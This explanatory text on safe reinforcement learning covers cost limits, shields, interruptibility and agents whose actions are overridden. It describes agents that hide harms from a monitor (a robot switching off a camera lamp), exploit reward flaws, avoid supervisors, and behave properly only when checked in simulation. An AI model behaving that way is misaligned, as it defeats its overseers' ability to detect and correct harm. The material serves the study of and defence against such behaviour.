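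In their alternative, the cost is 1 on every step where the character shows a given behaviour and 0 otherwise. The average cost is then the share of time spent on that behaviour, so a designer can write "in lava at most 1% of the time" as a limit of 0.01 without first studying typical costs. To require a behaviour instead of limiting it, the designer swaps the 0s and 1s.

The method needed two additions. When the researchers set an impossible requirement, never to touch the ground, the multiplier kept growing until learning collapsed, and learning did not recover after they replaced the requirement with a feasible one. They prevented this by making the weights on the reward and the costs add to 1. When they imposed five requirements at once, the character satisfied them all but stopped trying to reach its goal. They therefore added a constraint that it reach the goal in 99% of episodes, and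 let that constraint's multiplier also strengthen the ordinary reward. The character then learned to reach the goal while meeting all five requirements. The same approach worked with four behavioural requirements in a much larger world with buildings, tunnels and uneven ground, although training took up to 50 million steps.

A limit on the share of time spent in violation does not restrict how the violations are distributed across episodes. A character that stands in lava for one whole episode in a hundred can meet the same 1% limit as one that touches lava briefly in every episode.

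### Learning the constraint from demonstrations

Sometimes a designer can't write down the cost but can show the agent how to behave. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik et al., 2021) gives the example of an expert who takes the longer of two bridges to a goal because a lion is sitting on the shorter one. The simulator doesn't include the lion, but an agent that knows the reward can still infer that something must be wrong with the shorter bridge, since the expert gave up reward to avoid it.

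Their method trains a classifier to label each state-action pair as allowed or forbidden. The method first trains a policy under the current labels, then adjusts the classifier to allow what the expert does and forbid what only the policy does, and repeats both steps. An extra term discourages the classifier from forbidding more than is needed to explain the expert's behaviour.

In one test of reward hacking, an agent was supposed to drive around a track and earned 3 points whenever it drove onto certain tiles, but it could earn more by stepping back and forth on one tile. After learning from an expert that drove full laps, the agent drove around the track as intended. In another test, the researchers took constraints learned from a four-legged robot and applied them to a simpler robot and to a four-legged one with two disabled legs. Both performed as well as an expert. Constraints from two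 alternative methods also prevented violations, but they were so restrictive that the robots did their tasks badly.

The method assumes that actions have predictable results and that the expert never breaks the constraint, so it can't learn a limit such as 0.05 breakages. It may also learn the wrong kind of rule. If staff always steer the courier robot along the long route, the simplest explanation is that the corridor is forbidden, and the robot would keep avoiding the corridor even after someone moved the vase.

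*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) learns the cost from people's preferences instead, then enforces it with the standard loop.

### When the cost misses the harm

Suppose the designer uses the camera's records as the cost. The camera records nothing in the corridor when the lamp is off, and the penalty of 20 for recorded breakages no longer applies to the robot.

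| Option | Return | Recorded breakages | Actual breakages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long route | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Short route, lamp off | 6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Short route, lamp on | 7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Switching off the lamp on every trip satisfies the limit of 0.05 and returns 6. The best policy leaves the lamp on for a quarter of its trips, which raises recorded breakages to the limit and returns 6.25. This policy takes the short route every time and breaks 0.2 vases per trip, four times the intended limit. The training curves would look excellent, with a higher return than before and a recorded cost exactly at the limit. The multiplier would also settle at 5 instead of 15, as if the requirement had become easier to meet.

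The designer can add a second cost, equal to 1 for switching off the lamp, and set its limit to 0. The best return is then 4.75 again. This works because a cost can depend on the action as well as the state, so constraints can limit both behaviour and outcomes.

Like rewards, cost constraints can't limit purposes the way they limit behaviours. The new cost counts every use of the switch, including uses meant to save electricity. To forbid only the uses meant to hide breakages, the designer would need a cost function that could already distinguish the robot's reasons for using the switch.

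### Constrained training of language models

Developers often train language models on people's judgements of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A harmful answer can still score well if it is helpful enough. *Safe RLHF* (2023) therefore trained one model to predict helpfulness, used as the reward, and another to predict harmfulness, used as the cost. It then alternated between updating the language model and updating the multiplier on the cost. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extended this to models that also handle images.

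*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) adapts the specification of behaviour by rates to GRPO, a widely used training method for language models. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each one by how far its reward is from the group's average, divided by the group's spread. If the algorithm combines the reward and the costs before this division, raising the multiplier on one cost changes the spread, and therefore the weight of the reward and the other costs. To avoid this, the method scales the reward and each cost separately before combining them.

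They tested this on a model with 3 billion parameters that plans a car's path from images. After learning from recorded driving, the model stayed within the drivable area in 78.9% of real scenes. Constrained training raised this to 92.8%. A reward that fell to zero after any serious violation raised it only to 80.0%, because the model learned little from scenes where every attempt scored zero. The constrained model still missed its target of 99%, and it made less progress along the route than before. In harder, synthetic scenes, it stayed within the drivable area only 83.0% of the time.

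In a second test, the researchers rewarded models for short solutions to school mathematics problems and made correctness a constraint. A model with 7 billion parameters trained with the new method got 88.7% of the problems right, using 257 tokens (pieces of text) on average. A competing method without learned multipliers produced solutions half as long, but only 76.8% were right. The older constrained method, based on PPO, was about as accurate as the new one (89.1%) but used 328 tokens.

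*SafeDojo* (2026) later applied the approach to robots controlled by models that combine vision, language and action. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) applied it to clinical agents, with limits on both safety violations and the cost of diagnostic tests.

For chatbots, the cost is usually another model's prediction of how harmful people would find an answer. If the people whose ratings trained that model failed to notice a kind of harm, the model assigns no cost to answers with that harm.

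### What the limit guarantees

The limit applies to the average cost, so some episodes can still have very high costs. *Saute RL* (2022) reports the full range of costs for a simulated car. With constrained policy optimisation, the average cost was 16.75 per episode, but the worst tenth of episodes had costs of at least 53. A PID method had a lower average, 13.72, but its worst hundredth of episodes had costs of at least 83, compared with 73 for constrained policy optimisation.

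Some newer methods set stricter limits. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), one successor to *Safe RLHF* replaces the limit on average cost with a guarantee that holds with high confidence, and another constrains the whole distribution of costs. Each state can also have its own multiplier, but *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that using a neural network to set these multipliers makes oscillation worse, and that the network may wrongly penalise safe states close to dangerous ones.

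Theory for the standard loop covers only the policy at the end of a successful search, which real training runs may not reach. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, carried out 2,480 training runs on eight simulated robot tasks. They tested each way of setting the multiplier at two cost limits per task, which gave 16 cases for each. The average cost near the end of training was above the limit in 4 cases with the ordinary update and 7 with the PID update, although they tested only one PID setting, which left out the term for rising costs.

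Some of these excesses were tiny, such as 25.35 against a limit of 25, but others were large. In one navigation task with a limit of 10, the PID agents had an average cost of 27.47 and a return of 22.34, while agents with the ordinary update kept to the limit and had a return of 6.62. Anyone who compared only the returns would have preferred the agents that exceeded the limit. Results also varied so much between runs that a method could meet the limit on average while some of its agents exceeded it.

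### Choosing a limit and watching the training

A limit is easiest to choose when it is a rate that people can discuss, such as breakages per hundred trips. The designer should then find out how the best return changes with the limit. For the courier, each extra breakage allowed raises the best return by 15 until the limit reaches 0.2. Above that, the limit has no effect, because even the short route causes no more breakages than that. Spoor and colleagues found that the relationship between limit and return differs greatly between tasks and even within one task, and they recommend testing a method at several limits.

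Training with a stricter limit than the real one is sensible. If the office trains its courier with a limit of 0.04, the best policy takes the short route on a fifth of trips and has an average return of 4.6, which is 0.15 less per trip than under the real limit. Achiam and colleagues instead created a margin by adding the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost. In their tests, this almost completely made up for the algorithm's approximation errors.

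The final check needs more than 100 trips to tell a compliant courier from one that breaks 0.08 vases per trip. A courier exactly at the limit breaks 5 vases in 100 trips on average, but it will break 8 or more in about one of every eight sets of 100 trips.

During training, the designer should plot the return, each cost and each multiplier separately. If the cost and the multiplier keep rising and falling in turn, training is oscillating, and the last policy may be very different from the average one. Slower multiplier updates or a PID controller may help. Roy and colleagues also found that multipliers overshoot when the algorithm updates them very often using data from old policies. A multiplier that only climbs suggests that the limit is impossible to meet or that the agent has not yet learned how. If a multiplier falls to zero, the limit may be too loose to constrain the agent, or the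 agent may have found a way to keep its costs from being recorded.

The multiplier's starting value matters too. *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for the safe reinforcement learning library OmniSafe, warns that a high initial multiplier or learning rate can leave the agent with little reward, and that low ones can lead to violations. When Achiam and colleagues started the multiplier at 1,000, their simplest robot stayed within its limit, but its return was substantially lower.

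Even a well-tuned run will usually break the limit while the agent learns, because the standard loop raises the penalty multiplier only after too many violations have occurred. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the same risk when the multiplier adjusts too slowly. The designer should therefore count violations during training as well as those of the final policy. If even a few would be unacceptable, the agent has to learn in a simulator or behind a component that checks each action before the agent carries it out.

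## Blocking actions with a shield

A shield is a component between the agent and its environment that blocks actions it classifies as unsafe. Unlike a cost limit, it can work from the first step of training, because it can intervene before the agent has done any damage. But the designer has to supply a rule defining what must not happen and a model of how it could happen.

### Blocking or penalising

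*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) argues that blocking an action can work better than giving it a large negative reward, because larger rewards later can outweigh the penalty. For instance, with a penalty of 20 per breakage, any bonus above 1 for fast deliveries makes the courier robot use the corridor again. If a shield blocks the corridor, the robot takes the long route whatever the bonus.

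Leike and colleagues add that errors in the agent's model could make this weakness of penalties worse. A model-based courier that estimates the chance of a breakage at 2% instead of 20% expects an average penalty of 0.4 per trip instead of 4.

The main drawback they see is that people have to understand which actions can lead to unacceptable outcomes. A designer who penalises broken vases only has to recognise a broken vase, because the agent learns by trial and error which actions break it. Blocking those actions requires somebody to know in advance which ones could break the vase.

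### Computing which actions are safe

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) showed how to identify dangerous actions from a safety rule and a rough model of the environment. In their main example, an agent opens and closes the inlet valve of a hot water tank and must learn which water levels use the least energy. The safety rule, written in temporal logic, requires that the tank never run dry or overflow, and that the valve stay in each new position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

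The model only has to describe which outcomes are possible, not their probabilities. The tank holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. The level can therefore rise by up to 2 litres per second while the valve is open and fall by up to 1 litre per second while it is closed.

The next step is to find the states from which the agent can stay safe for ever. A tank at 99 litres has not overflowed, but it may do so within a second if the valve has to stay open. The standard algorithm starts with $F$, the set of all states that do not break the rule, and repeatedly removes those that offer no safe way to continue:

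$$W_0 = F, \qquad W_{i+1} = \{\, s \in W_i : \text{some action keeps every possible next state in } W_i \,\}$$

The algorithm stops when a pass removes nothing. The remaining set, $W$, contains exactly the states from which the agent can always avoid a violation. The shield allows an action only if every next state possible under the model lies in $W$.

Suppose we measure the water level in whole litres. The first pass removes the states at 98 litres or more in which the valve must stay open for at least another second. The second pass removes the states at 96 litres or more in which it must stay open for another two seconds. Opening the valve at 94 litres could lead to one of these states, so the shield blocks opening it above 93 litres. The shield also blocks closing the valve below 4 litres, because three seconds of outflow could empty the tank.

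Alshiekh and colleagues proved that such a shield prevents every violation, and that it blocks an action only if, under the model, the action could make a violation unavoidable. Both results assume that the model covers everything the real tank can do. If a pipe bursts and the tank starts losing 5 litres per second, the guarantee no longer holds.

### Offering a list or correcting the choice

A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can let the agent choose freely and replace any unsafe choice. Giving a list requires a learning algorithm that can handle a changing set of actions. Replacing unsafe choices works with any algorithm, and even with a frozen policy trained without a shield. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent rank several actions, so that the shield can carry out the highest-ranked safe one.

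The designer must decide what replaces an unsafe action. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) suggests a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action available, or the safe action with the highest Q-value. Suppose a courier robot has stopped learning and always chooses the short route, which the shield blocks. If the shield substitutes the safe action with the highest Q-value, the robot takes the long route and earns a reward of 4. If it substitutes "wait" instead, the robot stays at its desk, chooses the short route again at the next step and never delivers anything.

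### Allowing some risk

A shield of this kind bars the courier robot from the short route because the vase might break there. It would do so even if the vase broke on only one trip in a million. If every route carried some risk, the shield would block them all and the robot could not leave its desk.

A probabilistic shield instead calculates the risk of each action and compares it with a threshold $\theta$. In Pranger and Könighofer's version, the risk is

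$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, p_{\min}(s')$$

where $p_{\min}(s')$ is the lowest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from $s'$, over all policies the agent could follow. The shield allows every action whose risk is at most $\theta$. If there are none, it allows only the least risky ones.

We can treat the courier's choice of route as a single action. The short route has a risk of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2, so a threshold of 0.05 bars it. The robot then always takes the long route and earns 4, compared with 4.75 under an average limit of 0.05 breakages per trip. Changing the threshold doesn't recover the difference, because any threshold below 0.2 bars the short route and any threshold of 0.2 or more lets the robot take it every time. The shield checks each action separately, so it can't limit the short route to a quarter of trips, as the average limit does.

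The first probabilistic shield, introduced by Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), used a relative threshold. It allows an action if $\delta$ times that action's risk is no greater than the risk of the safest action. If the safest action has a risk of 0.1 and $\delta$ is 0.5, the agent may take actions with a risk of up to 0.2. The shield always allows at least one action. But when the safest action has no risk, as with the courier's long route, any $\delta$ above 0 blocks every action that has any risk.

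Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the game Pac-Man. They learned how the ghosts move by watching them in small mazes, and left the dots that Pac-Man eats out of the model because they don't affect safety. For a typical maze, this reduced the number of states from about $10^{50}$ to $10^{12}$. The shield looked ten steps ahead. The results are averages over 300 training games, with larger mazes for more ghosts:

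| Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

With three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep Pac-Man from being surrounded. Computing the shield for the largest maze took about six hours on one processor core. In a second test, with forklifts in a warehouse, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the share of successful episodes from 16% to 71%.

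### Why small risks add up

Suppose a delivery takes the courier past twenty vases. At each one it can squeeze past, with a 0.05 chance of breaking the vase, or go round. The shield calculates the risk of squeezing past on the assumption that the robot will act as safely as possible afterwards. It therefore allows the robot to squeeze past the first vase, and by the same calculation every other vase. If the risks are independent, the probability of at least one breakage is

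$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can break the rule with high probability. They mention a stricter calculation, which assumes that the agent will take the most dangerous actions afterwards, but it can block every action. In this example, even going round the first vase would have a risk of 0.62, because the calculation assumes that the robot will squeeze past the other nineteen.

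A related weakness is that a shield with a short lookahead can allow actions that lead to danger later. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment in which the agent chooses between two roads and must stay on the chosen road for 100 steps. One road is safe, while the other gives more reward but may lead to an unsafe state. With a threshold of 0.05 and a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the dangerous road, and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. With a lookahead of 100 steps, it took the safe road and no episodes were unsafe, but its reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12.

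### Limits that hold for the whole run

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, looked for shields that keep the probability of disaster over a whole run below a limit, whatever the agent does. They proved that, in general, no such shield can also allow every safe policy.

A shield cannot always enforce a limit on the probability of an outcome without interfering with agents that are within the limit, because it observes only one course of events. Suppose a fair coin toss sends a courier robot to the east or west wing of a building. Each wing has a shortcut that is certain to break a vase, and the probability of breaking one must not exceed 0.5. A robot that would take the shortcut in only one wing is within the limit, but a robot that would take it in both wings breaks a vase every time. When a robot asks for the shortcut in the east wing,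 the shield has no information about what the robot would have done in the west wing. If the shield allows both shortcuts, it lets some robots exceed the limit. If it blocks either one, it interferes with a robot that is within the limit.

Heck and colleagues therefore designed several compromises. For their optimistic shield, they assume that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in situations that did not arise. This shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it can allow an unsafe one. For their pessimistic shield, they assume that the agent would have acted as unsafely as possible in those situations. This shield keeps the agent within the risk limit but allows little more than a shield that tolerates no risk.

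A third design starts by allowing only the safest actions and adds permissions one at a time. Each permission comes from a log of what the agent tried to do in particular circumstances. Before adding a permission, the program calculates the highest risk that any permitted policy could have with it in place, and rejects it if that risk exceeds the limit. The log can come from earlier runs ("offline") or grow during use ("online"). The online version may update only between episodes, since updating in the middle of one would void the guarantee.

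The next table compares these shields on four simulated tasks with a limit of 0.2. The agent had learned to maximise reward without regard to safety. Each entry gives the probability of disaster, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield left unchanged.

| Task | No risk allowed | Fixed threshold per action | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 0, 2% | 0.125, 74% | 0.125, 94% | 0.125, 97% |
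| Battery management | 0, 77% | 0.479, 100% | 0.062, 87% | 0.097, 91% |
| Drone delivery | 0, 21% | 0.240, 100% | 0.160, 54% | 0.200, 66% |
| Larger drone delivery | 0, 16% | 0.139, 92% | 0.197, 73% | 0.200, 74% |

The fixed-threshold variant of Jansen and colleagues' shield broke the limit in two of the four tasks. In the larger drone task it stayed within the limit and interfered less than the new shields, but nothing guaranteed this. The new shields need a lot of data, and most came close to their final permissiveness only after about 40,000 additions.

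These shields check the probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions, so they can allow the courier's best mixture. Taking the short route a quarter of the time has a risk of 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, exactly the limit, and earns 4.75. But if the robot tries to take the short route 26% of the time, the shield replaces the whole choice with the safest actions instead of reducing the 26% to 25%, so the robot always takes the long route. A Q-learner that always picks the action with the highest value would try to take the short route every time, and the shield would always make it take the long one.

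### Shields for uncertain models

All these calculations assume that the designer knows the true probabilities. Suppose the designer instead estimates the risk by watching the courier pass the vase ten times. There is an 11% chance that nothing breaks, in which case a shield that used the observed frequency would put the risk at 0 and allow the courier to use the corridor.

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) use a range for each probability and plan for the worst value in it. After ten passes without a breakage, the standard 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.31, so the corridor stays closed. If the designer had no other information about the long route, they would need 72 trips without a breakage to bring the upper end of its interval below 0.05.

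Their shield keeps a violation budget, the probability of breaking the rule that the agent may still use up. With each choice of action, the agent also assigns a budget $v_a(s')$ to every state that might follow. If $y$ is the current budget, the shield accepts the choice only if

$$\mathbb{E}_{a}\left[\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\, v_a(s')\right] \le y$$

where $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ contains all the transition probabilities that fit the data. No state may receive less than the lowest risk achievable from it in the worst case, so a state with a broken vase always uses a budget of 1.

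Suppose the designer has seen 20 breakages in 100 passes along the short route and knows the long route has nothing to break. The interval for the short route runs from 0.13 to 0.29. With a budget of 0.05, the robot may take the short route on 0.05 / 0.29, or about 17%, of its trips, for a return of about 4.5. As the data accumulate, the share of short trips approaches 25% and the return approaches 4.75.

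Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved that every policy their shield accepts is safe for all probabilities in the ranges. They also proved that, under some conditions on the model, the best policy the shield accepts earns as much reward as the best safe policy. This is compatible with Heck and colleagues' proof, because here the agent has to commit in advance. In the example with two wings, it would have to assign the whole budget to one wing before the coin lands.

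In the experiments, the researchers took between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state. Shields based on observed frequencies earned high rewards, but they often broke the required limit when the number of samples was small or moderate. The robust shields met the limit throughout, but they earned less at first, and the researchers could not construct them from very few samples. Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes in each of three training runs, so the theorem is stronger evidence than the experiments. The method also needs a simulator that can start from any state, which a designer working with a physical robot may not have.

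### Learning the model during training

Brorholt and colleagues designed a shield for agents that must collect their data in the real environment. The designer specifies which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The program estimates a range for each transition's probability from the agent's experience and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes.

A cautious shield of this kind can prevent its own improvement. If it blocks an action because there are too few data, the agent never tries the action and so never collects more. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield on the 5% of steps when it explores at random. Without this exception, agents in two of the five test environments missed better routes. The shield still reduces accidents in training, but it cannot rule them out because the agent sometimes ignores it.

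In one environment, the agent earned rewards for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well. Without a shield, the final policy crashed in 99.2% of episodes. With the learned shield it crashed in about 4%, roughly the same as with a shield that used the true probabilities (4.5%), but its reward was much lower (8.27 compared with 19.86).

The learned shield did less well in a simulation of aircraft avoiding collisions, where 8.3% of episodes with the final policy were unsafe, above the 5% threshold. Usually no action met the threshold, so the shield allowed those close to the safest. It also kept the agent on a mediocre route, because the program had narrower ranges for familiar states than for unexplored ones that might have been safer. Updating the shield more often can make the agent less safe. In an environment where an ant has to get past a predator, updating every 250 episodes instead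 of every 1,000 raised the share of unsafe episodes from 4.5% to 9.7%.

### Building a shield with Tempest

Until recently, adding a shield to an ordinary training program took a lot of specialist work. Pranger and Könighofer's library TempestPy connects Tempest, a program that computes shields, to the standard Python interface for reinforcement learning. The designer supplies a model in a language called PRISM, a property such as "reach an unsafe state within 15 steps", and a threshold. Tempest calculates the risk of every action in every state once, before training, so the designer can change the threshold without repeating the calculation.

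The designer also has to write a function that maps each of the agent's observations to a state of the model. For MiniGridSafe, a set of grid worlds, the library generates the model. Pranger and Könighofer tested shields in one of these worlds, where the agent crosses slippery ground beside lava. With shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the agent earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell into the lava. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training.

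In a second test, the agent had to avoid another character that patrolled a fixed route. Tempest computed the shield on the assumption that this character would always make the worst move for the agent, with a threshold of 0. The shielded agent soon learned to reach its goal and consistently avoided the patroller, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid it effectively. The grids in these tests are small, and Tempest can so far handle only small state spaces because it lists every state separately. Someone also has to write a model for each new environment.

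### Whether a shield supplies foresight

For a rule about vases, a shield largely gives a model-free agent the foresight it lacks. The courier robot's table contains nothing about a broken vase, but the shield's model does, so the robot avoids the corridor before anything has broken.

A shield can also remain effective when the robot switches off the lamp. When the camera's records served as the cost, the robot could switch off the lamp and then use the corridor any number of times. If the shield's model gives the vase a one-in-five chance of breaking on each pass, the short route has a risk of 0.2 whether the lamp is on or off. But a shield that learned its model from the camera's records would count every pass in the dark as a pass without a breakage, and its estimate of the risk would fall until it allowed the robot to use the corridor.

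A shield uses a model to look ahead, so it can enforce rules only about behaviour and outcomes that the model can express. Like rewards and cost limits, it can't enforce a rule about intention, such as a ban on deception or spoofing, unless the model already includes a way to detect that intention.

A shield also doesn't change the agent's aims. The courier takes the long route only because the short one is blocked, and its reward still doesn't depend on the vase. If builders open a shorter passage that is full of vases and missing from the model, the courier would earn more reward by taking it.

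### Removing the shield after training

Alshiekh and colleagues say that a shield that corrects the agent's actions must stay on after training, because the final policy may still include unsafe actions. This risk depends partly on whether the learning rule credits the action the agent chose or the one the shield substituted for it.

An agent that chooses from a list of safe actions never tries the others, so their entries in a table of values keep their starting values. While shielded, the courier behaves the same whether its entries start at 0 or at 10, a value a designer might choose to encourage exploration. Once the shield is removed, a courier whose entries started at 0 will still prefer the long route, worth 4, but one whose entries started at 10 will take the short route on its first trip.

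A shield is rarely slow enough to justify removing it. In Heck and colleagues' tests, even the slowest shield handled about 700 decisions per second on a single processor core, including the time to simulate the environment. A better reason to remove a shield is that the building has changed and the model is out of date, but then the designer should replace the shield. Anyone who still wants to do without one can first run the policy in a simulator, where the shield records the actions it would have blocked but lets them through.

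## How the agent learns when its actions are overridden

An agent that trains behind a shield, or under a supervisor who sometimes takes control, often carries out actions that its policy did not choose. Some learning rules lead the agent to act as if these overrides never happened, while others lead it to take them into account, possibly by avoiding the supervisor.

### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it receives no reward. Outdoor work therefore yields an average reward of at most 0.5 per step, which gives the robot a reason to stay indoors even though the outdoor boxes matter more. Trying to fix this by deleting the interrupted episodes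 from the training data is also likely to bias what the robot learns.

Orseau and Armstrong instead treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy. When the agent is in state $s$, it follows

$$\theta I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + \big(1 - \theta I(s)\big)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is the policy that the interruption imposes (such as "stop moving"), $I(s)$ is the probability that the agent should be interrupted in situation $s$, and $\theta$ is the probability that the agent then obeys. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, its own policy approaches the one that would be best if nobody interrupted the agent again. Such an agent has no reason to prevent interruptions or to seek them.

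They proved that Q-learning has this property and that Sarsa, another standard method, does not. Sarsa updates its estimates using the next action the agent takes, even if an interruption forces it. In their counterexample, the agent can earn 1 per step by passing through a state where interruptions happen, or 0.9 per step by avoiding that state. With a discount factor of 0.5, avoiding the state is worth 1.8. Passing through it is worth 2 without interruptions but less than 1.8 if they happen at least half the time, in which case Sarsa learns to avoid it. They correct this with a small change, called Safe Sarsa, that uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy in the update.

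The guarantee requires the agent to ignore some interruptions. If it obeyed every one, it might never learn what the forbidden actions are worth, so $\theta$ has to start below 1 and rise gradually. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, the agent obeys 90% of interruptions on its 100th visit to a state and 99% on its 10,000th. Someone training a physical robot may not want it to ignore the stop button even one time in ten.

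### The action chosen and the action executed

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended this work from interruptions to overrides of any kind. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds one component to the usual states, actions, transitions and rewards:

$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

This is the probability that the agent executes action $a$ in state $s$ when its policy is $\pi$. In an ordinary decision process, it is $\pi(a \mid s)$. With a shield, it is zero for every blocked action. It can also represent a damaged motor, or a supervisor who examines the whole policy before letting the agent act. Langlois and Everitt call $\pi$ the virtual policy and the resulting pattern of executed actions the empirical policy. *Discovering Agents* (2022) redraws their causal diagram to show that the agent sees only the state when it chooses,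 not the result of the override.

The comparison covers four learning methods. The first three keep a table of values and, after each step, move the entry for the *executed* action towards a target. The fourth searches for the policy with the highest total reward and doesn't need a table.

| Method | Target or objective | Contains the override? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ | No |
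| Virtual Sarsa | $r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$, with $a'$ drawn from $\pi$ | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | $r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$, with $a'$ drawn from $P_A$ | Yes, from the next step on |
| Reward maximisation | $\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$, with every action drawn from $P_A$ | Yes, at every step |

Virtual Sarsa makes the same change as Safe Sarsa. Evolution strategies, an example of the fourth method, try out variations of a policy and repeatedly move the policy towards those that get more reward.

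### A guard at the corridor

Suppose a guard stands at the entrance to the courier's narrow corridor, one step from the desk. When the robot tries to enter, the guard sends it the long way round nine times in ten, and the whole trip then takes 8 steps and gives a return of 2. If the guard lets the robot pass, the return is the usual 7. Trying the front entrance therefore gives an average return of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 7 = 2.5, compared with 4 for taking the long route from the start. An unwatched side door into the corridor adds one step to the short route and gives a return of 6.

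From the front entrance, going in is worth 8 and going round is worth 3. With no discounting, the value of walking up to that entrance is as follows under each target:

- **Q-learning:** −1 + max(8, 3) = 7.
- **Virtual Sarsa:** −1 + 8 = 7, because the policy would choose to go in.
- **Empirical Sarsa:** −1 + (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 8) = 2.5, because the robot usually ends up going round.

Reward maximisation also gives 2.5, the average return. With the first two methods, the robot learns to walk up to the guard on every trip, even though any other route would earn more. With the other two, it learns to use the side door. The robot at the front entrance gets into the corridor on 10% of trips and breaks a vase on 2%, while the robot at the side door breaks one on 20%.

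If somebody locks the side door, the robots that take the guard into account switch to the long route and break nothing. Adapting to an override is therefore not always bad, depending on whether the best way to avoid the override is also what the designer wanted.

### Why the rules differ

Langlois and Everitt proved a proposition for each method. The one for reward maximisation follows from the definitions. The objective is the reward the agent actually collects, including when its actions are overridden, so its best policy is the best one for the modified process.

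Overrides do not change the solution to the Q-learning equations, because $P_A$ does not appear in them. The reward and the next state follow from the executed action, and the maximum covers every action, including those a supervisor would override. Virtual Sarsa reaches the same solution because its target uses the agent's own policy, which becomes optimal for the unmodified process as it improves.

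With empirical Sarsa, the values are correct for the case where the agent executes an action and overrides continue afterwards. But the agent picks the action with the highest value as if it were sure to execute it, so it accounts for later overrides but ignores one that is about to happen. The courier avoids the guarded entrance when it plans from the desk, but if it ends up at the entrance anyway, it tries to go in, because going in has the higher value (8 versus 3).

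Langlois and Everitt use this to distinguish two ways an agent can avoid an override. It can steer towards states where the override does not apply, as the courier does with the side door, or it can change its present action or its policy to avoid triggering the override. An agent has reason to do only the first under empirical Sarsa, both under reward maximisation, and neither under Q-learning or virtual Sarsa.

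Empirical Sarsa may also have no policy to settle on. An appendix to *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* gives an example with three actions. The first is worth 2 and the second −2, while the third gives a reward of 1 and lets the agent choose again. A supervisor replaces the third action with the second only if the policy always chooses the third. As long as the agent sometimes chooses another action, the third is worth at least 2.8, so the agent should always choose it. Once it does, the third action's value falls to −0.8 and the first becomes better.

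Langlois and Everitt proved separately that the three table-based methods reach the solutions described in the propositions, provided that a solution exists and the agent keeps executing every action in every state. Random exploration may not ensure that every action keeps being executed, because the supervisor can override exploratory actions too. If the guard stopped the courier every time, the value of going in would stay at its initial setting, and the proof would not apply.

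### Three experiments

The first experiment tested a supervisor who checks an agent in simulation. The agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one, and it gets the other task 10% of the time. In either task, it can do the work properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Proper work earns a reward of 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earns 1 and 3. Before the agent acts in the real task, the supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a penalty of 3.

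Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times for 10 million steps, and every run of a given algorithm produced the same policy. The average returns in the table follow from the rewards.

| Algorithm | Task it chooses | In the simulation | In the real task | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it | −2.6 |
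| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Works properly | Exploits the flaw | 2.7 |

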